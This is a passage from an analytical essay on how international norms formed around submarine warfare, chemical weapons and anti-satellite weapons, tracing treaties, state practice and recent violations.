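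The serious argument was about the survivors. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires both sides, after a battle at sea, to take "all possible measures" to search for the shipwrecked. USI of India's *Sinking of IRIS Dena and Rules* found that the submarine's departure without a search appeared inconsistent with that duty. Kraska thinks the United States met it by promptly contacting Sri Lanka. The US Navy has confirmed that it notified Sri Lankan authorities, but most public reports don't indicate that the *Charlotte* itself called for help.

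Just Security concludes there was no breach either way, because the frigate had sent its own distress call and rescuers arrived within the hour. The sources also disagree about how much danger the submarine would have faced by staying. Heritage Foundation's *Submarine Warfare 101* points to another Iranian warship nearby, while Just Security knew of no escort and assumed the area was fairly safe.

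Nobody in this dispute claimed that submarines are exempt from the duty. The American command described the rescue as something that "U.S. forces planned for", and defenders of the attack argued about what was feasible. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, that is good evidence that the norm exists. It is weaker evidence that the norm constrains anyone, because a submarine risks little by passing on a location once it is clear of the area.

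Just Security traces the allowance for military necessity partly to the concern that Dönitz had raised. But a Hague convention of 1907 had already limited the duty to search for survivors to what "military interests permit". For warships, the exception is therefore older than Germany's submarine campaigns against merchant ships. Its extension to merchant ships, however, departs from the 1936 text.

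### Owning, selling and using submarines

Britain's naval superiority did very little to help it restrict submarines through arms control. It tried twice to abolish them and failed because states that wanted to keep them refused to give them up. The Washington conference set no limit on submarine numbers after France asked for a large fleet. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit themselves to 52,700 tons of submarines each, but these limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

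No lasting export regime for submarines arose either. The 1919 peace treaty barred Germany from building or exporting them, but German designers kept working through a Dutch company, and Finland and Spain built submarines to its designs. Since the 1960s Germany has sold submarines to more than a dozen navies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement among arms suppliers, lists submarines among many other weapons but lets each government decide its own sales.

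Germany's practice only partly became the norm for using submarines. It prevailed at sea from 1939 to 1945, when every major navy had strong reasons to break the written rule, and part of it survives in the American exceptions for merchant ships. But it did not become the accepted rule. Germany defended it as a reprisal, the Nuremberg judges rejected much of it, and the 1936 text still binds its parties. As the first large-scale user, Germany showed other navies what submarines could do to trade, but they had their own reasons to do the same.

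## Chemical weapons: who turned a wartime weapon into a banned one?

Germany was the first to use lethal gas on a large scale in the First World War, and its enemies soon did the same. In the Second World War, they used almost no gas on the battlefield, although unrestricted submarine warfare resumed within weeks. Governments later agreed to a ban that required them to destroy their stocks. Germany had no say in the first ban after the First World War, and the two countries with the most gas joined the later ban after decades of defending their right to keep it.

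### A ban on a weapon nobody had

Governments first banned gas shells at the Hague conference of 1899, before any army had one. The text, in ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, committed its parties not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It applied only in wars between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much.

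The United States refused to join the 1899 Hague ban on gas shells. Mahan, its naval delegate, argued that nobody could say whether a shell that didn't yet exist would be crueller than the ones already in use, and that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He thought it illogical to worry about choking soldiers with gas when a navy could lawfully sink an ironclad at night and drown several hundred men. He also didn't want to restrict American inventors. Britain had made its agreement conditional on everyone else's, so it stayed out as well and didn't join until 1907.

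Germany, France and Belgium were all parties to the declaration. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over French and Algerian soldiers. Germany argued that the declaration did not apply because it had fired no projectile. It also accused the French of using gas first, since French troops had carried tear-gas grenades. According to Price and Tannenwald, it also said that gas was no more cruel than blowing men to pieces with artillery.

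These arguments don't fit together well. Saying that a cylinder is not a projectile means accepting the rule and looking for a gap in it, but if the argument about cruelty is right, there was no reason for the rule at all. The rule did have a gap, though, because its drafters had imagined gas arriving in shells, the way armies delivered most things.

Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, five months after Ypres, and some of it drifted back over its own trenches. By early 1916, France was firing shells filled with phosgene, a deadlier gas. Germany used similar shells, and neither side could still claim to be following the wording of the 1899 Hague declaration. Both called their attacks retaliation. When French aircraft bombed Ludwigshafen in May 1915, France justified the risk to civilians by pointing out that the factories there made the gas, as ICRC's *Is arms control over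 emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?* recounts.

Germany was the first to use gas on a large scale, and other armies copied it very quickly. But they were responding to a weapon already in use against them, and they blamed Germany for starting. After the war, few governments argued that widespread use had made gas lawful.

Some officers and chemists argued that gas was humane. Britain listed 180,983 of its soldiers as gassed, of whom no more than 6,062 (3.3%) died, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Bullets and shrapnel killed a much larger share of the men they hit. The comparison leaves out the survivors' damaged lungs and eyes. It also doesn't account for masks, which most soldiers on the Western Front had by the later years of the war.

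### From an export ban to a ban on use

The Treaty of Versailles in 1919 forbade Germany to make or import poison gas, on the grounds that its use was already prohibited. That legal claim was doubtful, but other governments soon cited it as a precedent.

The victors' own officers did not want a wider ban. In 1920 Britain put the question of gas to the military advisers of the new League of Nations. They answered that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other methods if armies used it only on soldiers, and that limits on peacetime production would not prevent its use in war. Experts from the five main naval powers reached much the same view at Washington, but their governments overruled them in a 1922 treaty, which France never ratified. The officers' wish to keep gas counts against the idea that governments banned it because soldiers thought it useless.

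Governments returned to the subject in May 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) gives the fullest account, following the debates through the conference minutes. The League was so eager for the United States, a non-member, to take part that it had promised to avoid any clause Washington might find hard to ratify. The American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed that the parties ban exports of gas meant for war.

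Countries without a chemical industry saw at once that an export ban would leave the producers with their gas and everyone else with no way to get any. Brazil's delegate said so on the first day of discussion. Hungary, whose peace treaty barred it from having gas, asked for an exception for masks and other protection. The conference's military committee agreed almost unanimously that a ban on trade was worth little without a ban on use. Italy's General de Marinis, whose country could make gas, also warned that the export ban would give producers a disproportionate advantage.

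The lawyers could not agree that international law already prohibited gas. Poland suggested leaving the question to a later conference on arms manufacture. Britain and Italy preferred a special conference, which they hoped Soviet Russia might attend. The matter might have ended there, but on 5 June the Swiss delegate objected that the conference could do more than express an intention. Burton responded with a ready-made text, the gas article from the Washington treaty. Delegates accepted it, with a Polish addition on bacteriological weapons, and signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June.

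Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the separate protocol. NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, attributes the idea to France. In the debates Zanders describes, Switzerland and the United States did more to bring it about, while France was lukewarm and preferred guarantees against war itself. Either way, most of the wording came from an American draft. In May, the United States had asked for a different rule that would have suited a country with a large chemical industry well, but the states without such an industry rejected it.

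### A promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of gas in war but not its possession. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which made it a contract, so a state attacked with gas could reply with gas. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they ratified. They would observe the Protocol only towards other parties, and only until that party's forces or its allies' forces broke it. In practice the Protocol was a promise not to use gas first, and it gave no protection to colonies or rebels.

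The United States then failed to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which it had proposed. The army's Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry and veterans' groups campaigned against it, and its supporters in the Senate withdrew it in 1926 without a vote. Senator David Reed complained that it would stop the country from gassing "the next savage race" it fought and force it to use bullets and bayonets instead. The Protocol took effect in 1928 without the United States. Even so, American presidents kept to it, and the military acquired no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937, according to *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, an encyclopedia article.

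The United States ratified the Geneva Protocol only in 1975, half a century after writing its first draft. Its forces had used tear gas in Vietnam and sprayed herbicides over forests and crops there, and it maintained that the Protocol covered neither. In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that it covered both, with Australia, Portugal and the United States opposed. When it ratified, the United States kept its own reading of the law but gave up the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation around its bases, and limited tear gas to defensive purposes such as rescuing aircrew.

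### Italy in Ethiopia and Japan in China

Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. That December, Italian aircraft began dropping and spraying mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Italy mostly denied or concealed the attacks and, when pressed, spoke of reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. It also told the League that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". The League had already imposed limited sanctions on Italy for the invasion, and it added none for the use of gas.

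Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Its army used gas in China many times from 1937, often against troops with no masks, but did not use it on any significant scale against American or British forces. In June 1942 President Roosevelt threatened to retaliate in kind if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other ally. Japanese use seems to have declined afterwards, though it did not stop.

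Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation for this pattern, since neither victim could respond with gas. The declaration of 1899 had applied only among its parties, who saw themselves as a society of civilised states, and Price and Tannenwald offer a second explanation, that the rule against gas kept some of that character. European officials who expected gas in the next war among themselves were alarmed by its use in Ethiopia, but others considered colonial wars a separate category. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because the peoples whom Europeans called uncivilised usually also lacked a chemical industry.

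### Why the major powers held back

When the Second World War began, most governments expected gas attacks, and Britain had issued tens of millions of masks to civilians. Yet the major powers' armies did not use gas against each other, although Germany murdered over a million people in gas chambers during the war.

Each side is usually said to have held back from using gas because it feared a reply in kind, and there is good evidence for this. In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. Germany by then led in chemical weapons. Its chemists had discovered nerve agents, the deadliest chemical weapons, which kill by paralysing the muscles used for breathing, and its factories made about 12,000 tonnes of one of them, tabun. The Allies had no nerve agents, but German experts told Hitler that they probably did, partly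 because American journals had stopped publishing on related chemicals. Germany therefore held back partly because it did not know that it alone had nerve agents.

Price and Tannenwald accept that threats of retaliation mattered, but think they don't fully explain why gas was not used. Air raids with incendiary bombs also invited retaliation, and killed far more people than gas had in the First World War, yet both sides carried them out. The two argue that governments feared a reply with gas more than one with fire because they already treated the use of gas as a line that a state might or might not cross, and that this distinction came more from politics than from chemistry.

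They also see a good deal of luck in it. Delegates in the 1920s agreed to ban gas because they believed they were only restating the 1899 rule, which earlier delegates had accepted because they thought it trivial. Lobbyists for the chemical industry and gas-warfare departments helped by accident. To win tariffs and budgets, they spread wildly exaggerated stories of whole cities wiped out from the air, and the public concluded that governments should ban the weapon. Armies then had less reason to train with gas or plan around it, so in 1939 they were poorly prepared to use it.

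Their best example is the Pacific war. By 1945 American troops were fighting soldiers dug into caves, where gas would have been very effective, and Japan had little ability to retaliate. American forces used flamethrowers instead. The example is a bit weaker than it looks, because until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas in the Pacific might have led to its use in Europe, and Japan could still have attacked Chinese cities with it. The United States therefore had only about three months in which it could have used gas with little to fear. Some senior officers, including General Marshall, the army chief of staff, were willing to consider it, and the war ended before an invasion of Japan forced a decision.

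Restraint was not always principled. Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed in 1940. In July 1944 Churchill dismissed the moral objections to using gas on Germany and asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of the idea. They advised against it because they expected it to do more harm than good. The historian Ulf Schmidt, quoted in E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, thinks scholars have not acknowledged how close the Allies came to a full-scale chemical attack.

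*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments had condemned all three before the war and wanted to limit them when it began. The limits on submarines broke down first, followed by those on bombing, but gas was never used. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight a war. He argues that a service whose preferred way of fighting includes a weapon will treat an accident as an enemy provocation and press for escalation, while one that dislikes the weapon will play the accident down.

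Two incidents fit this well. In September 1939 Polish mustard-gas mines killed two German soldiers at a bridge near Jasło, and Germany did not retaliate with gas. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying mustard bombs. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed over 80, and the Allies kept the gas secret instead of blaming Germany. By contrast, the British took the sinking of the *Athenia* in 1939 as proof that Germany had begun unrestricted submarine warfare.

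Legro's theory also doesn't depend on who was ahead. The German navy had built its submarine arm to attack trade, so the rules restricted its main task. The German army relied on fast advances and hundreds of thousands of horses, and contaminated ground would have slowed both. But culture is hard to separate from usefulness here, since an army may dislike a weapon simply because it doesn't help with the war it expects to fight.

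Fear of retaliation was probably the main restraint on chemical weapons from 1939 to 1945. It explains the threats, Germany's caution with tabun, and why Japan treated Chinese and American troops differently. The older ban helped less directly, by keeping gas out of ordinary military planning and making any use of it a momentous decision. The ban's effect is easier to see after the war. Price and Tannenwald list Korea, Indochina, Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan as wars in which a stronger side did without chemical weapons even though it had no reprisal to fear. Some of these examples need qualifying. Historians have since documented French units pumping toxic gas into caves in Algeria, and Vietnam belongs on the list only if tear gas doesn't count as a chemical weapon. The list also leaves out Egypt, which bombed villages in Yemen with gas in the 1960s.

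### Iraq and its suppliers

Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988, and against its own Kurdish citizens. An attack on the town of Halabja in March 1988 killed several thousand people. United Nations experts confirmed the use of gas in 1984, but the United States and several European governments did not want Iran to win, and Iraq faced little punishment.

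Iraq's excuses still show that by the 1980s a government that used gas no longer thought it could defend the weapon itself. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, then claimed to support the general rule against it while pleading self-defence. Price and Tannenwald point out that neither Iraq nor Italy before it revived the German argument that gas was no worse than other weapons.

Much of Iraq's programme depended on chemicals and equipment from firms in West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and elsewhere. Iraq could often buy them through ordinary trade because the same ingredients go into pesticides, inks and plastics. Several governments responded in 1984 by restricting exports of particular chemicals, but their lists differed, so Iraq could buy a chemical restricted in one country from another. Australia proposed that they compare lists. Fifteen countries and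 the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, and their arrangement became known as the Australia Group.

The Australia Group has no treaty and cannot compel its members. Members agree by consensus on which chemicals and equipment need an export licence, and later added biological materials, but each government decides its own licence applications. The group now has 43 members, counting the European Union. India, long a critic of such export-control groups, joined in 2018, while Russia and China are still not members.

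This was close to what the United States had asked for in 1925. It succeeded in 1985 because the suppliers did not need the buyers' agreement and targeted a few suspect purchasers, leaving most trade alone. But the objection from 1925 survived. Developing countries complained that rich states were using the fear of weapons to hold back their chemical industries, and in 1992 the group promised to review its controls to win their support for a global treaty. Australia, which organised the regime, had no chemical weapons, and its influence came from being a supplier that the others trusted to record its meetings.

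### What the two largest holders decided

Governments had been meeting in Geneva since the late 1960s to discuss a complete ban on chemical weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the world's stocks, and the talks progressed when those two countries changed their positions.

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft treaty that would have banned possession of chemical weapons. Inspectors could have demanded access to government sites at short notice, and governments would have had no right to refuse. Many diplomats suspected that the United States had included the inspection terms because it expected the Soviet Union to reject them. At the same time the Reagan administration was asking Congress for money to build new chemical weapons, and it resumed production in 1987.

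That same year the Soviet Union accepted inspections that countries could not refuse. The United States now had to consider the possibility of foreign inspectors entering its own laboratories and intelligence buildings, and by 1991 it was proposing to weaken the inspection clause it had written. The final treaty lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country, but the host may shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. No member demanded such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

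In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. The agreement never formally took effect, but it made a global treaty believable because the two countries with the largest stocks had agreed to destroy much of them.

The United States at first wanted to keep 2% of its stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty, and to keep the right to retaliate with gas. Other governments objected that this would divide the world into states allowed the weapon and states forbidden it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done with nuclear weapons. Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, in which American troops had prepared for Iraqi gas attacks that never came. The United States could by then retaliate with precision weapons,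 so it gave up less by dropping the demands than it would have in 1960.

Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, after the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, put forward a compromise text. Governments signed it in Paris in January 1993. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, so they have no right to reply in kind. The convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its type and quantity fit a permitted use, such as industry or medicine. Zanders traces this definition by purpose back to League committees that took up the questions left open in 1925. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare.

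The treaty needed 65 ratifications, from any countries, to take effect. Hungary supplied the sixty-fifth in late 1996, before either the United States or Russia had joined, so the treaty would start in April 1997 whether or not they did. The United States had drafted much of it, but if it stayed out, it would have no seat on the treaty's governing council and would face limits on its chemical trade. The Senate approved the treaty with days to spare, and Russia followed that November.

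On this record, the two largest holders controlled when a ban on possession became possible and had most influence over its inspections. Other governments brought about the ban on use, refused to let the holders keep a reserve, and set a threshold for the treaty's entry into force that neither holder could block. Arab states tried and failed to tie the treaty to Israel's nuclear weapons. Egypt has stayed out of the treaty on those grounds, but it has not argued that using gas is acceptable.

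### Stockpiles and violations

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, together about 94% of the total. Both missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, verified the destruction, which was the largest of a declared arsenal under any treaty.

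Russia may have kept chemical weapons that it did not declare. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. A similar agent poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denied involvement in both poisonings.

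Syria joined the convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus that killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and kept some back. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped chlorine and sarin on several towns, including Douma in April 2018, where 43 people died. They also attributed a mustard-gas attack to the Islamic State group. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. The OPCW said there might be more than a hundred sites to examine, compared with the 27 that Assad's government had declared.

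The OPCW confirmed in three reports between November 2024 and June 2025 that samples from the front in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans in war, but it did not determine who had used it. The United States had concluded in May 2024 that Russia was using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services said that such use had become widespread and described soldiers being driven out of trenches by gas and then shot. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of doing the same.

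The evidence on Sudan is thinner. In 2025 the United States determined that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the Rapid Support Forces, a rival paramilitary group. The United States imposed sanctions but published little of its evidence. Journalists traced footage of chlorine barrels to sites near an oil refinery north of Khartoum. Sudan's government denied the charge.

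Gas has therefore returned mainly where the attacker expected no gas attack in return, as in Ethiopia. Russia's use in Ukraine is the most serious of these cases for the ban, because Russia once had the world's largest stockpile and sits on the United Nations Security Council. Every accused government has denied using gas, and none has claimed a right to use it.

### Results for use, possession and trade

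The norm on using chemical weapons did not follow the practice of Germany, their first large-scale user. Other armies quickly copied Germany in 1915, but governments later organised against the practice. The United States supplied the text of the 1925 ban, but states without a chemical industry had changed what it covered, and the rule took hold even though the United States did not ratify it for decades. The rule has worked well between powers that could retaliate, but it has been poor protection for people who could not.

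States without chemical weapons could condemn them, but a ban on possession required Washington and Moscow to destroy their own stockpiles. The leaders here were the two states with the largest stockpiles, and both had to act, as they had for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even then, they did not get the reserve stockpile or the right to retaliate in kind that the United States had wanted.

Supplier countries created the export regime, the Australia Group, as one would expect if leaders set the rules. But they acted as a group, and the country that chaired it had no chemical weapons. The regime made gas harder to obtain, but not impossible. Syria built its arsenal while the group was operating. It also dropped chlorine from helicopters, and chlorine is sold almost everywhere for treating water.

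## Space: when do other states copy a leader's restraint?

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy any more satellites in missile tests, and by January 2025 another 37 states had made the same promise. None of the 37 had ever run such a test, while Russia, China and India, which had, did not join. An older rule lets satellites pass over any country without permission. The Soviet Union at first objected to American spy satellites but accepted them within six years of the first launch, by which time it was flying its own.

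### The right to fly overhead

Foreign aircraft need a state's permission to enter the airspace above its territory. In the mid-1950s nobody had settled whether this rule applied to satellites, which cross many countries whatever their owners intend. Eisenhower's government cared about the answer because it knew little about Soviet bombers and missiles and wanted to photograph them. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's aircraft, but the Soviet government refused. It protested when American camera balloons drifted across its territory in 1956, and again when U-2 spy planes followed.

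The US government had already approved a small satellite in May 1955. *NSC 5520*, the National Security Council policy paper behind that decision, repeated a scientific panel's advice to start work at once and to re-examine international law on "Freedom of Space". Publicly, the satellite was a contribution to the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme. In the mid-1980s the historians Walter McDougall and Stephen Ambrose argued that its real purpose was to establish a right of overflight that spy satellites could later use. According to The Space Review, they relied on a version of *NSC 5520* that was cryptic and still partly classified. Historians now broadly accept that overflight mattered, but disagree about how important it was compared with science and prestige.

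The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. It passed over other countries, and no government made a diplomatic protest. According to *One Small Ball in the Air*, the Eisenhower administration saw Sputnik less as a military threat than as a help in establishing freedom of space. A few days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians might have unintentionally done the United States a good turn. The Soviets had not asked permission to fly Sputnik over other countries, so they could hardly insist that other countries get permission to fly satellites over the Soviet Union.

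Washington still moved carefully. The Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for the 374th NSC Meeting* shows that the Pentagon needed the president's approval before launching the first satellites able to photograph the Soviet Union. By December 1959, the National Security Council's *NSC 5918* proposed using such satellites as soon as practicable, within limits set by the president. The first film returned from orbit in August 1960, three months after Soviet forces shot down a U-2.

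Moscow then tried to distinguish flying overhead from spying. In 1962 it proposed United Nations principles that would have condemned using satellites to gather intelligence. Its first photographic satellite reached orbit that April. As Soviet pictures improved, the objection became less useful, and Moscow dropped it in late 1963. In their 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which largely meant spy satellites.

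The United States thus got the rule it wanted, but the Soviet Union set the precedent. The Soviets were ahead in launching satellites and did not intend to protect American ones. Washington had little need to persuade anyone, because both states could gain from the same freedom and any other rule would have made most satellites unlawful.

The rule has since held even when a state had reason to break it. In March 2026 an Iranian missile attack on a base in Saudi Arabia wounded 12 American service members. Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence before the attack, according to a CNN report described in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). The United States could have destroyed Russian satellites, but there is no sign that it tried. *Contesting the heavens* (Bower and Lantis, 2023), a study of US space diplomacy, found that no state had ever destroyed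 or permanently disabled another's satellite. Secure World Foundation (2026), an American group that studies space security, reports that armed forces in current wars use only non-destructive methods against satellites, such as jamming. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of this restraint, especially for the United States, which depends on satellites more than any other country.

### What the 1967 treaty left alone

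The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space or to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in it. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. But it does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit, missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, or weapons fired at satellites from the ground. Spy satellites are also lawful. Bower and Lantis credit the United States and its allies with establishing that "peaceful" uses of space include military ones as long as they are not aggressive.

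The two leaders gave up little by accepting these limits. A bomb in orbit would have been less accurate and harder to control than a missile in a silo, and both countries were building hundreds of silos. Neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so a ban on claiming it protected whichever one lost the race. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft in June 1966, and governments agreed on a text by December, which is very fast for an arms agreement. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, two strong rivals wanted much the same thing.

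The two were also lenient with each other about the treaty's limits. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a weapon that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a circuit. In November 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said this did not break the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit and the tests probably carried no nuclear warhead.

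The treaty faced a harder test in early 2024, when American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the treaty. China abstained. Russia denied the accusation and said it opposed nuclear weapons in space, so it did not openly challenge the treaty's ban on them.

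### A Soviet pause and an American test

The United States developed the first anti-satellite weapons. In October 1959 a missile launched from an American bomber passed close to an American satellite, and during the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on Pacific islands to destroy satellites if war came. A nuclear test in space in 1962 had already shown the drawback of such weapons when its radiation crippled several satellites, including Britain's first. The United States retired its last nuclear anti-satellite system in 1975.

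In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union began testing a different kind of anti-satellite weapon, an interceptor that entered orbit, caught up with its target and exploded beside it. Moscow stopped the tests in the early 1970s and resumed them in 1976. By then the Soviet Union was the only country with a working anti-satellite weapon, and President Ford ordered an American one in January 1977.

Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, offered talks but kept that programme going, partly to give Moscow a reason to negotiate. Delegations met in Helsinki, Bern and Vienna between June 1978 and June 1979. The Soviet side wanted limits on the American space shuttle, which was still under construction and would be able to pick satellites out of orbit. It also wanted to remain free to act against satellites that did something hostile over its territory, and refused to protect the satellites of third countries such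 as China. Some American officials opposed a test ban until their own weapon had caught up. The talks lapsed, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended any chance of reviving them. The argument over the shuttle shows that space technology was already entering Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where inspectors can't easily tell weapons from tools.

Moscow next proposed a treaty at the United Nations in 1981 against placing weapons in space, and in 1983 a broader one that would also have banned anti-satellite tests and eliminated existing systems. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as others also refrained. The Soviet Union had last tested such a weapon in June 1982.

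The Soviet Union, the leader in anti-satellite weapons, had stopped testing them and invited the United States to do the same. But it had already tested its interceptor about twenty times, and the United States had not yet hit anything with its new missile, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet lead in place. The Reagan administration also doubted that it could verify a ban, and it had just begun research on missile defences in space that a ban might have restricted. On 13 September 1985 an American F-15 fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old American research satellite.

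Soviet restraint did spread to the United States through Congress, which controlled the money and was more willing to copy the pause. According to *Golden Dome*, a Lowy Institute article on American policy, Congress barred further tests against objects in space later in 1985 for as long as Moscow held off, and the next year Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988. Research continued under another name, and in 1986 the missile defence programme deliberately crashed two American spacecraft into each other in orbit. But for about two decades neither country destroyed another satellite with a missile.

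### Defending the existing rules

After the Cold War the United States was ahead in nearly every use of space, and the 1967 treaty suited it. Bower and Lantis call its later diplomacy "antipreneurship", the deliberate defence of existing rules against people who want new ones. An antipreneur stays in the talks and argues, for example by denying that a problem exists or finding fault with the proposed solution. It may also use procedural rules, above all the requirement for consensus, to keep a proposal from reaching formal negotiation, or offer a modest voluntary limit to draw support away from a stricter one.

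Bower and Lantis read every American statement on space weapons in three United Nations forums from 2000 on, along with the main Chinese and Russian proposals, and found all of these tactics. In the early 2000s American officials said there was "simply no problem in outer space for arms control to solve". They also arranged for the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus, to discuss the subject without negotiating. After 2008 they stopped denying that there was a problem and criticised the proposed treaty instead.

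China and Russia introduced that treaty in February 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would ban placing weapons in space, and using or threatening force against objects there. Bower and Lantis trace the two sides' reasons as follows:

| Issue | China and Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | American missile interceptors in orbit, which could weaken their nuclear deterrents | Missiles, lasers and jammers on the ground that can reach satellites |
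| What to limit | Weapons placed in space | Behaviour, because too many civilian spacecraft could serve as weapons |
| Ground-based anti-satellite missiles | Already covered by the ban on using force | Left free to develop, so the draft favours its sponsors |
| Checking compliance | Governments can negotiate this later | A treaty without checks is worthless, and adequate checks are unrealistic |

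China and the United States were each right about the other's motives. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in January 2007, a year before it and Russia proposed a treaty aimed mainly at weapons in orbit. The United States shot down a failing spy satellite on 20 February 2008, eight days after the proposal, and said it did so only because the satellite carried toxic fuel.

 

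American opposition was only part of the reason the draft stalled. Bower and Lantis found that China and Russia would not take it out of the Conference on Disarmament, because they wanted to keep their vetoes there. The two countries had wide support, especially in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and Canada had already shown with landmines that a coalition could leave a consensus forum and write its treaty elsewhere.

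The idea of antipreneurship also has a weakness. Bower and Lantis say that an American proposal for a new norm would count against their account, yet they treat the 2022 pledge as one more defensive concession. If that pledge does not count, it is hard to see what American proposal would. Stronger evidence for their account is that the core American objections barely changed under four presidents with very different attitudes to the United Nations, and have lasted since. Raju (2026) reports in *Space security governance* that in 2025 the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space when it came before a General Assembly committee.

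The sponsors' main fear, that the United States will put interceptors in orbit, has also become more concrete. The United States had no public plan to do this in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would include such interceptors.

### The 2022 pledge

Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. China destroyed one in a test in 2007, and the United States intercepted one in 2008. India destroyed one of its own satellites in March 2019, and Russia did the same in November 2021. The Chinese test produced more than 3,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. The Russian test produced more than 1,500 and forced the seven people aboard the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules.

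Five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct "destructive, direct-ascent" anti-satellite missile tests. A direct-ascent missile flies straight up to its target without first entering orbit. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* notes that the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge because debris in orbit makes it harder for the United States to reach and use its space systems. The pledge does not stop the United States from developing such missiles or firing them in a war, and it does not cover weapons based in orbit.

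The United States gave up little by making the pledge. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes it as confirming what had been implicit policy since 2008. The United States can also use missile defence tests to practise most of the skills needed to hit a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a missile able to carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can usually lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up, high enough to reach many satellites. A satellite is often an easier target than a missile because it follows a predictable path and releases no decoys.

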